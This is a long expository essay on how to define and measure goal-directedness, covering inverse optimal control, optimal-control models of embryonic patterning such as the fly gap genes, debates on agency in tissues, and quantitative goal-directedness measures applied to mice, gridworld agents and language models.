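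Ortega and Braun (2010) reach a similar result for probabilities in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*. They require a system's utilities to be real numbers, to add up across combined events and to rank more probable events higher. The utility of an event with probability P must then be α ln P + β, with α positive. On what they call a teleological interpretation, one event is more probable than another because it is more desirable. They use this conversion to model decision-makers with limited resources, which is reasonable, but it would be a poor test for purpose because it would also attribute a preference for sixes to a die loaded to land on six.

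Rudolf Kalman showed in 1964 that restricting the cost can exclude some control rules. He considered linear systems with linear control rules, and allowed only costs that are quadratic in the state and the action, with no reward for being away from the target. He proved that a stable rule is optimal for such a cost if and only if its *return difference* has a size of at least one at every frequency. To find the return difference, an engineer cuts the feedback loop, feeds in a steady oscillation of size one and subtracts the signal that comes back. Kalman's condition means that feedback never magnifies the effect of small variations in the system's components.

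The thermostat's rule, u = −k(x − g), always passes this test, because the size of its return difference at frequency ω is √(1 + k²/ω²), which is above one. The rule minimises the total of k²(x − g)² + u² over time. But the ball in a bowl of syrup obeys the same equation, so it minimises the same total.

Some stable rules fail. Suppose that a motor pulls a cart of unit mass towards a mark with a force equal to its distance from the mark, and brakes it with a force of b times its speed. The squared size of the return difference is

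1 + (b² − 2)/ω² + 1/ω⁴

which stays at or above one at every frequency only if b² is at least 2. With b = 1, the cart overshoots the mark by 16 per cent and then settles there, but no cost of Kalman's kind makes its rule optimal. A ball with momentum obeys the same equation, with b as the drag. In thick syrup it counts as optimal, and in thin oil it doesn't. Kalman's condition therefore separates well-damped systems from poorly damped ones, which is useful to engineers but has little to do with purpose. A patient with cerebellar damage whose hand overshoots a glass is still trying to pick it up.

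### Which costs to allow

Another restriction is to allow costs only on states and fix the passive process in advance. This rules out some simple behaviour. Suppose a mouse runs between the three corners of a triangular cage, numbered clockwise. Its passive process is to choose either of the other corners with equal probability, but it goes clockwise nine times out of ten. If this were an optimal policy in Todorov's sense, the second corner would have to be nine times as desirable as the third, the third nine times as desirable as the first, and the first nine times as desirable as the second. No three positive numbers satisfy all of these conditions, so no cost on corners can explain the circling.

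This restriction rules out some policies, but it would also exclude a night watchman walking a circuit, whose purpose is to keep going round. A modeller could include him by adding the previous corner to the state. A cost of −ln[u(y|x)/p(y|x)] for each move then makes his policy optimal. But the same formula works for every policy whose moves are all possible under the passive process, so the triviality problem returns. Which policies the restriction rules out depends on who decides what counts as a state.

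A better option is to measure part of the cost independently, such as the oxygen a walker consumes at different speeds. Even then, one undisturbed walk does not identify the target. *Inverse stochastic optimal controls* (2020) notes that the cost behind an optimal rule is generally not unique over a finite period, and a single observed path leaves even more possibilities. The walker's speed of 0.9, for instance, fits all the combinations below, but they predict different reactions to the push at t = 0.5.

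| Weight on missing, c | Mark, g | Speed before the push | Speed after the push | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| Unlimited | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.80 | 0.90 |

An observer who knows the cost of effort can therefore use one well-timed push to tell a walker who cares moderately about a distant mark from one who insists on reaching a nearer one. The inference works only because the observer has limited the candidates to this family of costs.

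Changing the surroundings is a more demanding test, because a cost that does more than restate a rule should predict how the rule will change. Suppose the walker learns that a steady wind will blow them back at a speed of 0.5. Under the original cost, they should now set out at 1.35 instead of 0.9. The artificial cost |u − κ|², where κ is the old rule, still predicts 0.9. If the walker speeds up at once, an observer has a reason to prefer the original cost.

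An ordinary thermostat fails this test because, when someone opens a window, it applies the same rule as before and lets the room settle at 18.5 °C. The rat that swims through the flooded maze passes at least one version of the test, since running would no longer work. If having a goal required passing the test, the engineer who readjusts the thermostat for a draughty house would have the goal of keeping the house warm, but the thermostat would not.

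## Embryonic development as an optimal control problem

Some biologists now describe embryos with the same mathematics used for the walker and the thermostat. They choose a cost, and sometimes a target pattern, and calculate how the cells should behave. The same equations can express three claims. Natural selection may have tuned a fixed mechanism, much as an engineer sets up a thermostat. The embryo itself may steer towards a stored pattern and correct its course. Or an experimenter may steer the tissue from outside. Each claim puts the target in a different place, and a close match between a real embryo and a calculated optimum doesn't show which claim is right.

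### How cells come to differ by position

Most cells in an embryo carry the same genes, so other factors must make them develop differently. One is a *morphogen*, a chemical signal whose concentration varies across the tissue and so carries information about position. In the "French flag" model, a cell takes one of three fates depending on whether the concentration is high, medium or low, which divides the tissue into three stripes.

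Suppose the morphogen concentration x micrometres from the source is e^(−x/100), and the thresholds between cell fates are 0.5 and 0.2. The boundaries then lie at 69 and 161 micrometres. If one embryo makes twice as much morphogen as usual, both boundaries move 69 micrometres further from the source, which takes the first three-quarters of the way to the second's usual position. Real embryos vary and their molecular processes are noisy, yet their patterns differ much less than this.

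Part of the explanation is that genes also affect each other through *gene regulatory networks*, sets of genes whose products turn one another up or down. In *Morphogen rules*, Briscoe and Small (2015) compare the early fly embryo with the vertebrate neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. Morphogens spread from opposite sides of both tissues, but the final boundaries don't strictly correspond to particular thresholds. The morphogens set the starting conditions, and networks of activating and repressing genes then position the boundaries. In *Precision of tissue patterning is controlled by dynamical properties*, Exelby, Herrera-Delgado and colleagues (2021) altered genes and their regulatory regions in the neural tube, and traced the sharpness of the boundaries to how the network behaves over time.

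### Signalling as the control

*Optimal control of gene regulatory networks for morphogen-driven tissue patterning* (Pezzotta and Briscoe, 2022) replaces the thresholds of the French flag model with a control problem. The state is the activity of the genes in a cell's network, and the target is the correct fate for that cell. The control is the signalling inside the cell, not the morphogen outside it. The cost combines the level of signalling with the time the cell takes to reach its fate. Solving the problem gives the cell's response to the morphogen, which is an assumption in the French flag model.

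A much simpler case shows how such a cost leads to a rule. Let x be the amount of one gene product, which decays at a rate of 1, and let u be the signalling that produces it, so that dx/dt = u − x. The cell has to raise x from 0 to 1, and each unit of time costs c + u²/2, where c is the price of delay. Bellman's equation gives

u = x + √(x² + 2c)

With c = 0.5, signalling rises from 1 to 2.4, and the cell reaches its fate after 0.88 units of time. With c = 2, signalling rises from 2 to 3.2, and the cell takes 0.48 units. The best level of signalling depends on the cell's own state, so two cells in the same concentration of morphogen may need to signal differently. This fits with the fact, which Pezzotta and Briscoe cite against the French flag model, that feedback in developing tissues breaks the link between morphogen concentration, signalling and position.

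Pezzotta and Briscoe report that their approach recovers key properties of the strategies seen in experimental data. Evidence from the neural tube also suggests that its cells use morphogens efficiently. In *Decoding of position in the developing neural tube from antiparallel morphogen gradients*, Zagorski, Tabata and colleagues measured signalling and gene activity in mouse embryos and chick tissue, and concluded that the way cells interpret the two opposing gradients minimises patterning errors.

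A match of this kind depends on how heavily the model penalises delay. As with the walker, it would mean more if someone independently measured part of the cost function, such as the energy that signalling uses. The target is also an input to the problem, so the calculation can explain why cells take a certain route to their fates, but not why those are the right fates.

### Deriving the fly's gap genes

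Sokolowski, Gregor and colleagues (2025), in *Deriving a genetic regulatory network from an optimization principle*, maximised a quantity that did not include a target pattern. They studied the four main *gap genes* of the fruit fly (hunchback, Krüppel, giant and knirps), which are active in broad bands along the embryo about two hours after fertilisation. Three signals from the mother act on these genes, which in turn control the genes that divide the body into segments.

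The researchers maximised *positional information*, the number of bits that the activity of the four gap genes provides about a nucleus's position between head and tail. A gene that is on in the front half and off in the back half provides one bit. In real embryos, the four genes together provide 4.2 to 4.3 bits, which is as much as knowing which of about 19 equal zones a nucleus is in.

With unlimited molecules and time, a network could identify each of the model's 70 nuclei without error, which would take about 6 bits. Sokolowski and colleagues therefore imposed a real embryo's limits. They fixed the mother's signals at their measured levels, the deadline at 166 minutes after fertilisation, and the maximum rates at which genes make their products. These rates allow each gap gene at most about 500 messenger RNA molecules and 6,000 proteins per nucleus. They also capped average use of these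 molecules at the real embryo's level, about 20 per cent of the maximum. The search could vary more than 50 other numbers, which set how strongly and at what concentrations each gene responds to the others and to the mother's signals.

The best match to the fly reached 4.2 bits of positional information, within about 0.1 bit of the real embryo. Its pattern of gene activity was very close to the measured one and located nuclei with a median error of about 1.5 per cent of the embryo's length. It also reproduced the strong mutual repression between hunchback and knirps and between giant and Krüppel. Fitting the model directly to the measured pattern instead gave less positional information and no significantly better match. In a further test, the optimisation also varied how fast gene products spread between nuclei, and the best values lay in a broad range around the measured one.

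Sokolowski and colleagues first biased the search towards the real pattern, then removed the bias and checked that the result was a true local optimum. Unbiased searches from random starting points sometimes found networks much like the fly's, but also found many others that provided about as much information through different patterns. The principle therefore better explains why the fly's network is so good than why the fly has this particular network.

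The gap gene network's performance is hard to attribute to chance. Among random networks within the same limits, at most about one in a million reached 4 bits, and none of more than a thousand optimisation runs exceeded 5 bits. Sokolowski and colleagues infer that selection was strong enough to push the gap genes towards the optimum. That seems reasonable for this network, although the calculation gives little evidence about what selection acted on along the way.

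### Adding a second requirement

Friedman, Tkačik and colleagues explored the alternatives in *From the possible to the optimal* (2026), using software that can optimise thousands of networks. The program calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the outcome of a whole simulated development, then adjusts all the parameters together. When they maximised positional information alone, the networks reached about 4.4 bits on average, and their patterns varied widely.

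They then required the pattern to scale with the embryo's length. Fly embryos vary in length by about 5 per cent either way, and the gap gene pattern stretches almost exactly in proportion, although the mother's signals don't. Two opposing signals can produce this scaling. In an embryo of length L, let one signal fall from the front as A = e^(−x/ℓ) and the other from the back as P = e^(−(L−x)/ℓ). A equals P halfway along the embryo, and A² equals P a third of the way along, whatever L is. A gene that responds to the right combination of the two signals therefore has a boundary that scales.

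About a fifth of the networks met this requirement fully, and these were much more alike. Of 67 fully scaling networks, 50 shared a pattern resembling part of the fly's, with Krüppel, knirps and giant active between two regions of hunchback. Most of these 50 had weak repression between genes active in neighbouring regions and strong repression between genes further apart, an arrangement that biologists had already proposed for the fly.

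Two requirements narrow the possibilities far more than one, but the second came from observing the same animal. A prediction about unfamiliar cases would be a harder test. Friedman and colleagues suggest one such prediction, that fewer arrangements should work if embryos vary more in length.

Different mechanisms can also produce similar patterns. In a simpler task, Friedman and colleagues optimised networks to divide the embryo into equal zones, and 107 four-gene networks did this and scaled fully. Their patterns were almost identical, but some networks relied mainly on the outside signals and others on interactions between the genes.

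### What an optimum explains

*Marr's three levels for embryonic development* (Brückner and Tkačik, 2025) offers a framework for these results. David Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed that researchers can study any information-processing system at three levels: the problem it solves, the algorithm that solves it, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. For the gap genes, the problem is to provide as much positional information as possible. The algorithm includes averaging over time and between neighbouring nuclei, and the parts are the genes and proteins.

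Brückner and Tkačik put both the optimal control approach and the gap gene derivation at the first level. They stress that one can calculate an optimum without claiming that evolution reached it. The optimum is a prediction that an embryo may or may not match. This is a good answer to the complaint that such work assumes perfect adaptation.

The optimal control description of the embryo resembles least-action principles, which also apply to a ball. But nobody has a reason to say that the ball *should* follow its path. For an embryo, natural selection supplies the reason, since flies with badly placed segments leave fewer offspring. Because both the ball and the embryo can be described as optimising, the discrimination test depends on this history of selection.

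A modeller can even write down a useful objective without knowing which pattern is correct. Brückner and Tkačik (2023), in *Information content and optimization of self-organized developmental systems*, wanted a measure for embryos that form patterns without a signal from outside. Let P be the distribution of whole patterns across many embryos, and let Q be the distribution that would result from choosing each cell's fate independently, in the same overall proportions. For embryos of N cells, the measure is

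U = D(P||Q)/N

Here relative entropy measures how far development gets from disorder, so higher values are better. As an example, a species might have embryos with two cells, each of which can become type A or type B. If the left cell always becomes A and the right cell always becomes B, U is 1 bit per cell. If half the embryos have this arrangement and the other half have the reverse, U is 0.5 bits per cell. If each cell's fate is an independent coin toss, U is 0.

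U can therefore detect cells in inconsistent places even when the overall proportions are right, which a target made only of proportions could not. But a species with A always on the right would also score 1 bit. So U can measure how reliable development is, but it can't detect an error shared by a whole population, such as heads at the wrong end. Brückner and Tkačik accept this and leave the choice between equally reproducible patterns to other biological considerations.

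### Steering a tissue from outside

In engineered control, the source of the target is obvious. *An optimal-control framework for reaction diffusion systems* (Ouchdiri, Faquir and colleagues, 2025) simulates a two-protein circuit that other researchers had built in mammalian cells. One protein, Nodal, increases the production of both, while the other, Lefty, inhibits Nodal and spreads about 29 times as readily as Nodal does. Left alone, the mixture forms stripes or spots, depending on the production rates.

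The control was extra production of either protein, which an experimenter might one day trigger with light. The cost function had the same form as the walker's, with a target pattern in place of the mark, and the researchers again worked backwards from the final mismatch. They started with stripes and chose four targets: two patterns of spots, a different set of stripes and a mixed pattern. The relative errors ranged from less than 0.1 to 2.4 per cent.

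These errors are small partly because the control problem was easy. The objective penalised control with a weight of only 10⁻¹², compared with 1 for missing the target, and the controller could act on every point of the tissue at every moment. The model also contained no random disturbances. *Hamiltonian bridge* (2024) sets up similar control problems for three interacting morphogens and for the positions and fates of cells in a sheet of tissue.

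*How Much Spatial Control Is Enough?* (Ouchdiri, Faquir and colleagues, 2026) then restricted the control to part of the tissue, as a beam of light would. It compared controlling one central square with controlling nine smaller squares of the same total area, for both a spotted and a radial target.

| Target | Coverage needed with one square | Coverage needed with nine squares |
|---|---|---|
| Spotted | 72.6% | 49.5% |
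| Radial | 85.7% | 72.6% |

The figures are the smallest coverages tested that kept the error within 2.5 per cent. Spreading out the controlled areas helps because the control reaches uncontrolled tissue only by diffusion. The error stayed small when uncontrolled points were, on average, within about 36 micrometres of a controlled area for the spotted target and 20 for the radial one. Nodal typically travels about 29 micrometres before it breaks down. Switching off the original control outside the chosen areas gave errors of at least 19.6 and 7.4 per cent, so the controller had to calculate a new plan.

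This simulated tissue contributes its own chemistry but doesn't reach the target by itself. A living embryo can sometimes contribute more if experimenters act on the right genes. *Mathematical modeling for developmental processes* (Iwasa, 2023) describes work on ascidians, or sea squirts, whose early embryos have seven cell types controlled by about 100 interacting genes. By manipulating a small subset of these genes, researchers can turn cells into any of the seven types. The embryo can evidently produce all seven types, but the experimenter chooses which type a manipulated cell becomes.

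### Do tissues seek a target?

In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) argue that many tissues do much more of the work themselves. They define an agent as a system that can promote its goals. An agent can pursue a goal without reaching it, so a human embryo that miscarries still had the goal of forming a child. A significant agent also runs a control loop with a setpoint, which corresponds to Powers's reference signal. Like William James, they take intelligence to be the ability to reach the same goal by different means. They think it comes in degrees, with a thermostat having a little and a piece of granite having none.

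Their most striking evidence comes from planarians, flatworms that can regrow their heads. In water containing barium, a planarian's head degenerates because barium blocks the movement of potassium that its cells need. The worm then grows a new head that tolerates barium, with increased activity in only a few genes. Levin and Resnik describe the barium as a completely novel stress. If so, evolution could not have specifically prepared the worm's route to a working head. The newts with oversized cells also form a kidney tubule of the right size by an unusual mechanism.

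Levin and Resnik also propose that needing little intervention from an experimenter is a practical sign that a system has goals of its own. In one of their examples, a treatment during the first 24 hours led an animal to regrow a leg over a year and a half. The treatment lasted about 0.2 per cent of that time, and nobody directed the individual cells. By comparison, the simulated Nodal–Lefty tissue needed continuing control over at least half its area.

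A small trigger with a large result is weak evidence of a goal, however. A nudge can send a ball over a ridge, and the ball then rolls to the bottom of the next valley without further help. The leg is more impressive because so many parts have to end up in the right arrangement, but this shows only that the animal already had a mechanism for making legs, not that the mechanism compares the growing leg with a stored target. The barium experiment is better evidence because it changes what the worm has to do to get a working head. Even there, cells might vary their gene activity until some survive, and the survivors might then build a head in the ordinary way.

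Levin and Resnik would not find this objection decisive. They agree that every such process has a chemical mechanism, but they say that talk of goals is justified when it leads to better prediction, control and discovery. They also say that detecting agency depends on the observer. Judging talk of goals by its results is a reasonable research policy, but it makes the claim about tissues weaker than it first sounds. If a goal exists wherever goal-based tools work well, its existence depends partly on which tools the observer has.

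Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, would limit the claim to certain kinds of system. They imagine moving a thing from its place to somewhere else in its normal environment. If it can keep itself going and reproduce there, it is a candidate for having goals. If it survives only when put back in a specific position, any goal probably belongs to the larger whole.

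Whole organisms usually pass, as do many cells and insect colonies, but genes, organs and most tissues fail. A skin graft, for example, dies unless it connects to a sufficient blood supply. Bourrat and Barron call it a fallacy to credit a part with a goal that belongs only to the whole, though they accept saying that the heart is *for* pumping blood as a convenient shorthand. On their account, the regrown leg would be evidence about the animal, not about the tissue in its stump. Planarians are a harder case for them because, as they acknowledge, researchers have successfully grafted and rearranged planarian tissue.

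The relocation test is clear, but it measures independence rather than steering. Some *retrotransposons*, stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome, pass it because they carry instructions for the proteins that copy them, although nothing suggests that they correct their course towards an end. Conversely, a tissue could detect and repair departures from a target shape but fail the test because it would die without a blood supply. Mammalian embryos are also a difficult case, since they have to implant and connect with the mother's blood supply to survive. Bourrat and Barron's argument is about who owns a goal, while Levin and Resnik's best evidence is about compensation. Bourrat and Barron also consider only the goals of survival and reproduction, so their test doesn't address whether a tissue stores a target shape.

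### Experiments that could separate the claims

Showing that selection produced a near-optimal design requires comparisons between species, because disturbing a single embryo cannot show this. Researchers could measure the size, timing and molecule numbers of another fly species' embryo, calculate the best networks within those limits, and only then look at its gap genes. Early work suggests that some relatives of the fruit fly have the same bands of gene activity in shifted or exchanged positions, as some of the alternative optima do, but Sokolowski and colleagues leave open whether the details match. If the limits differed between species but the networks did not, shared history would explain the fruit fly's network better than optimisation would.

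Whether an embryo steers depends on what happens during development, and Friedman and colleagues' simulations show why a good design isn't enough to establish that it does. When they removed only the second gene from one optimised network, expression of the fourth gene spread into the empty region. The new pattern was still fairly precise, but it no longer scaled with the embryo's length. The network followed the same rule as before, which now produced a different pattern.

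Experimenters can now make sudden changes in living fly embryos. *Optogenetic control of the Bicoid morphogen reveals fast and slow modes* (Singh, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes engineered, light-sensitive versions of Bicoid, one of the mother's signals. The genes giant and hunchback reacted quickly, whereas Krüppel was repressed after a delay. Researchers could use such responses to model the network's normal rule, then apply a disturbance for which that rule gives the wrong result. If the embryo still reached the normal pattern by a new route, it would pass the test that an ordinary thermostat fails.

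A return to the usual pattern would not be enough to show optimal control, because the pattern may simply be stable. *Stable developmental patterns of gene expression without morphogen gradients* (Majka, Becker and colleagues, 2024) uses simulations to study how patterns can last after the morphogens have faded. Genes that repress each other can hold a boundary in place much as the sides of a bowl hold a ball.

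Changing the suspected target is more informative. If something in a flatworm acts as a setpoint, altering it once should change the final shape after many different injuries, whereas altering an ordinary part of the mechanism should affect only the repair processes that use it. Some worms keep growing two heads after a brief electrical change, which is already some evidence for a setpoint. Researchers could also test this by putting two-headed worms in barium. If the target is separate from the means of reaching it, the worms should regrow two barium-tolerant heads.

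The simplest test for a tissue under an experimenter's control is to switch off the light. The Nodal–Lefty targets were patterns that the circuit forms at other production rates, so they should start to change once the light is off. A second test is to disturb the tissue while replaying a recorded sequence of light. If the tissue recovers only when a computer can observe it and recalculate the light, the computer is making the corrections towards the target.

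## Maximum entropy goal-directedness and prediction from a utility function

Levin and Resnik judge talk of goals partly by how well it predicts. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues made that standard quantitative. They define a variable as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that its behaviour can be predicted by assuming it optimises that function. They wanted to measure how strongly AI systems pursue goals, but the definition applies to anything that fits a causal model, and their main example is a mouse looking for cheese.

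The idea comes from Dennett's intentional stance. In *True Believers* (1981), he argued that any system whose behaviour the stance reliably predicts really has beliefs and desires. He then asked whether the lectern in his lecture room qualified, since someone could say that it stays put because it wants to be at the centre of the civilised world. One reason he gave for excluding it was that the stance adds no predictive power, because everybody already knew the lectern would do nothing.

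### From a causal model to a score

A mouse stands in the middle of a corridor. Cheese lies to the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse goes one way or the other. A causal model of this situation has an arrow from each cause to its effects and gives the probability of each variable given its causes. The cheese's position, S, affects the mouse's move, D, and both determine whether the mouse gets the cheese, T. The modeller picks D as the possible decision and T as the target, then adds a utility function, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

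The modeller now has to work out what a mouse with this utility function would do. Assuming perfect choices would leave out clumsy mice, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every average utility that the mouse could attain. For each one, they take the policy with the highest entropy, which is the most random way of doing that well. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its level of success. For a single decision, these policies have the form

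m(d|s) = e^(βU(d,s)) / Σ e^(βU(d′,s))

where U(d,s) is the expected utility of move d when the cheese is at s, and the sum runs over the available moves. If β is zero, the mouse tosses a coin. A large positive β makes it nearly always choose the better move, and a large negative β the worse one. For a series of decisions, the calculation runs backwards from the last one, as it does for the cost-to-go.

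The score is the accuracy of the best of these predictions minus the accuracy of a uniform guess:

max over β of E[ln m(D|S) − ln(1/n)]

Here n is the number of options, and E averages over what the mouse actually does. MacDermott and colleagues call this *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. It is measured in nats, and one bit is 0.69 nats.

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. The best-fitting policy gives that move the same probability, which requires e^(2β) = 4, so β is ln 2. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. The average for a uniform guess is −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19.

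| Mouse | Average utility | Best-fitting β | Score for cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 1 | ∞ | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always turns left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | −1 | −∞ | 0.69 |

The mouse that always turns left is perfectly predictable, but it scores zero because assuming that it wants cheese doesn't help anyone predict it.

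The score also measures evidence. If a mouse goes to the cheese in 16 runs out of 20, its record is about 47 times as probable under the best cheese-seeking model as under coin tossing.

### Three properties and a perfect cheese-avoider

MacDermott and colleagues prove that adding a constant to the utility function, or multiplying it by any nonzero number, does not change the score. This matters because utility has no natural unit. They adapted their measure from Brian Ziebart's method for inferring utilities from behaviour. If a modeller plugs a known utility function into that method, the result depends on the scale of the utilities. With utilities of ±1, the method predicts the perfect mouse's moves with an average log probability of −0.13. With ±2 the figure is −0.018, so the same mouse would seem more goal-directed.

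They also prove that the score lies between zero and the sum of ln n over all the decisions, where n is the number of options at each decision. Uniformly random behaviour scores zero, and a uniquely optimal policy scores the maximum. The maximum grows with the number of decisions, reaching about 6.9 for ten two-way choices, so a mouse in a long maze can score higher than an equally determined mouse in a corridor.

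Finally, a system scores zero for any utility that its decisions cannot affect. A barometer's needle falls before a storm, but moving the needle doesn't change the weather. For a utility that rewards storms, every policy for the needle therefore has the same expected utility. The most random of these policies is the uniform one, so the needle scores zero. This fits the direction test well, because the goal has to be something the decision influences, while the score depends on how the decision responds to what came before it.

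The perfect cheese-avoider scores 0.69 because multiplying a utility function by −1 doesn't change the score. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they are measuring how unlikely a level of performance is to be an accident. They add that anyone who prefers negative scores for worse-than-random behaviour can multiply the score by the appropriate sign. But neither version distinguishes a mouse that dislikes cheese from one that wants cheese but has a reversed sense of smell, as the test of error requires it to do.

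### Searching for an unknown utility function

A modeller who doesn't know the utility function can specify just the target variables and take the highest score over all the utility functions that depend on them. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three candidates: the mouse prefers getting it, prefers not getting it, or is indifferent.

The result is trivial if the target can be chosen freely. If the target includes the mouse's own move, the mouse that always turns left gets the maximum score of 0.69 for wanting to turn left, and every other deterministic policy also gets the maximum. The artificial cost |u − κ(x)|² had the same problem, since it made every control rule optimal. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goal-directedness towards variables that exclude the system's actions, and mention penalising complicated utility functions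 as an alternative.

Excluding actions from the target variables is not always enough. Suppose the target variables are where the cheese was and where the mouse ended up. Together they reveal the mouse's move, and a utility function can reward any combination of them. All four deterministic policies in the corridor then score 0.69. Excluding actions works only if the target variables also leave out some information about what the system did, as "cheese or no cheese" does.

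The score can also miss a real pattern if the utility function depends on too few variables. A mouse that runs clockwise round a triangular cage nine times out of ten visits the corners equally often, and so does a mouse that wanders at random. If both start at a random corner, they earn the same average utility however much each corner is worth, so the circling mouse scores zero. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a low score may only mean that someone measured the wrong variables.

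Another of their theorems implies that if the mouse's moves affect its hunger only through whether it gets the cheese, its score for cheese must be at least as high as its score for relieving hunger. They see this as an advantage, because an observer can find evidence of a goal without looking far into the future. It is a limitation for an account of final causes, because the score can never rank an end, such as relieving hunger, above the only means by which the mouse can affect it.

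### Tests on a windy cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid. An agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the row between them. On each move, wind has a 30 per cent chance of carrying the agent an extra square towards the cliff. The reward is 10 for the goal, −10 for a cliff square and −1 for any other square. The researchers scored each policy's goal-directedness with respect to this reward, and also with respect to the most predictive utility function that a small neural network could find.

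In one experiment, a good policy acted at random some of the time. With random actions 10 per cent of the time, it scored 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best utility function found. At 50 per cent the scores were 0.2 and 2.9, and at 90 per cent both were below 0.1. A fall is expected, but 2.4 is surprisingly low given that the optimal policy without random actions scored 37.8. A likely reason is that the model assigns lower probability to mistakes that lose more reward, whereas a random move next to the cliff may well lose a lot. The score therefore depends on the kind of mistakes a system makes as well as on how many.

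The other experiment enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored an optimal policy for each size.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Success at an easier task is weaker evidence of a goal, so the score for the true reward mostly falls. The other score stays high because the policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts this better. Here the researchers knew the goal, because they had computed the policy from it, and the measure still favoured a narrower one. (The search also missed the best answer for a one-square goal, where the true reward itself scores higher. With a neural network, the method guarantees only a lower bound.)

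### Agents and devices

The ball in a bowl is a harder case. Someone releases it on the left or the right, it rolls one way or the other, and it does or doesn't reach the bottom. Its causal model has the same arrows and probabilities as the perfect mouse's, so it also scores 0.69. Dennett's lectern scores higher, at ln 3, or 1.10, if its options are to stay, move left or move right and being at the centre has the highest utility. The measure compares a goal-based prediction only with a uniform guess, so it doesn't account for Dennett's reason for excluding the lectern.

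Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had already proposed a comparison with mechanical predictions. They describe a *device* by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an *agent* by the goal it pursues. They start with even odds between the two, then work out the average probability that a range of devices gives to the observed behaviour, M_d, and the average that a range of agents gives to it, M_a. By Bayes's rule, the probability that the system is an agent is

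M_a / (M_a + M_d)

A falling stone counts as a device because Newton's laws explain its parabolic path and a goal of reaching the ground does not. By the same reasoning, the ball should count as a device too. Orseau and colleagues call the thermostat borderline, since "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

The test used a triangle moving through a simulated maze with four coloured balloons. The devices respond only to the square in front of them and their own last move. Each agent has one of the balloons as its goal and usually takes the best step towards it. The table gives the surprise of each path (−ln of its probability) under each explanation, so the lower figure marks the better explanation.

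| Path of the triangle | Surprise if a device | Surprise if an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

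For the straight path, the odds in favour of an agent are more than 900 to 1. The path that switches balloons is classified as an agent's only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change their goals. Without that allowance, the path's surprise under the agent hypothesis is 92.1, and it is classified as a device's.

The choice of devices matters just as much. If they include every possible computer program, some of those programs compute what an agent would do, so the agent description can fit better by only a limited margin, however long the observation lasts. Penalising slow programs creates the opposite risk that everything looks like an agent, because the penalty doesn't apply to the agents' planning. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising complicated goals, and they describe the final probability as subjective.

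### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticise the cheese example. If the corridor contains no cheese, every strategy is equally good, so they argue that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. The score in this case is zero, but they reply that zero is also the highest possible score, which makes all behaviours equally goal-directed towards the cheese. The behaviours do score equally, but only because none of them provides any evidence of a goal.

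A related difficulty remains, because a mouse that searches an empty corridor also scores zero, although it may be looking for cheese as hard as ever. If cheese is missing from half the runs, the mouse from the first example scores 0.10 instead of 0.19, and all of that comes from the runs with cheese. The measure can therefore count Okasha's salmon, swimming home to a dried-up stream, as goal-directed only if it is also applied to other occasions when the stream was there.

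Rajcic and Søgaard next replace the mouse with a stone, which cannot move, so its random and optimal behaviour are the same. They concede that the definition may already cover this case, and it does if the model gives the stone only one option, because ln 1 is zero. But a careless modeller who allows the stone to stay, go left or go right can still get a positive score. The stone then behaves consistently with a cheese-avoider that is indifferent between staying and moving away. Such an agent would stay with probability 1/2, compared with 1/3 under random choice, which gives a score of 0.41.

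In their third case, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They doubt that the theorem about causal influence applies, since the mouse's choices may lead through different states. The definition still gives a score of zero, because all policies have the same expected utility and the most random of them is uniform.

They suggest that a later measure could help with the stone and the black hole. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask how much of its ability a system uses:

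(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance within its abilities − random performance)

This score distinguishes inability from lack of effort, which maximum entropy goal-directedness does not. A mouse that always follows its nose scores the maximum of 1, even if its nose is right only 80 per cent of the time. A mouse with a perfect nose and the same record would score 0.6, and one with a perfect nose that always goes the opposite way would score −1. The score is undefined near the black hole, where the best and random performances are equal and the formula divides zero by zero.

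### Which goal, and whose?

The objection about how finely to specify a goal is much stronger. It is a version of the ambiguity that Okasha finds in every behavioural definition of purpose. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, and whether it would still come if it could only eat the cheese later. If the same moves are optimal for two such goals in every observed run, a perfect mouse scores 0.69 for both.

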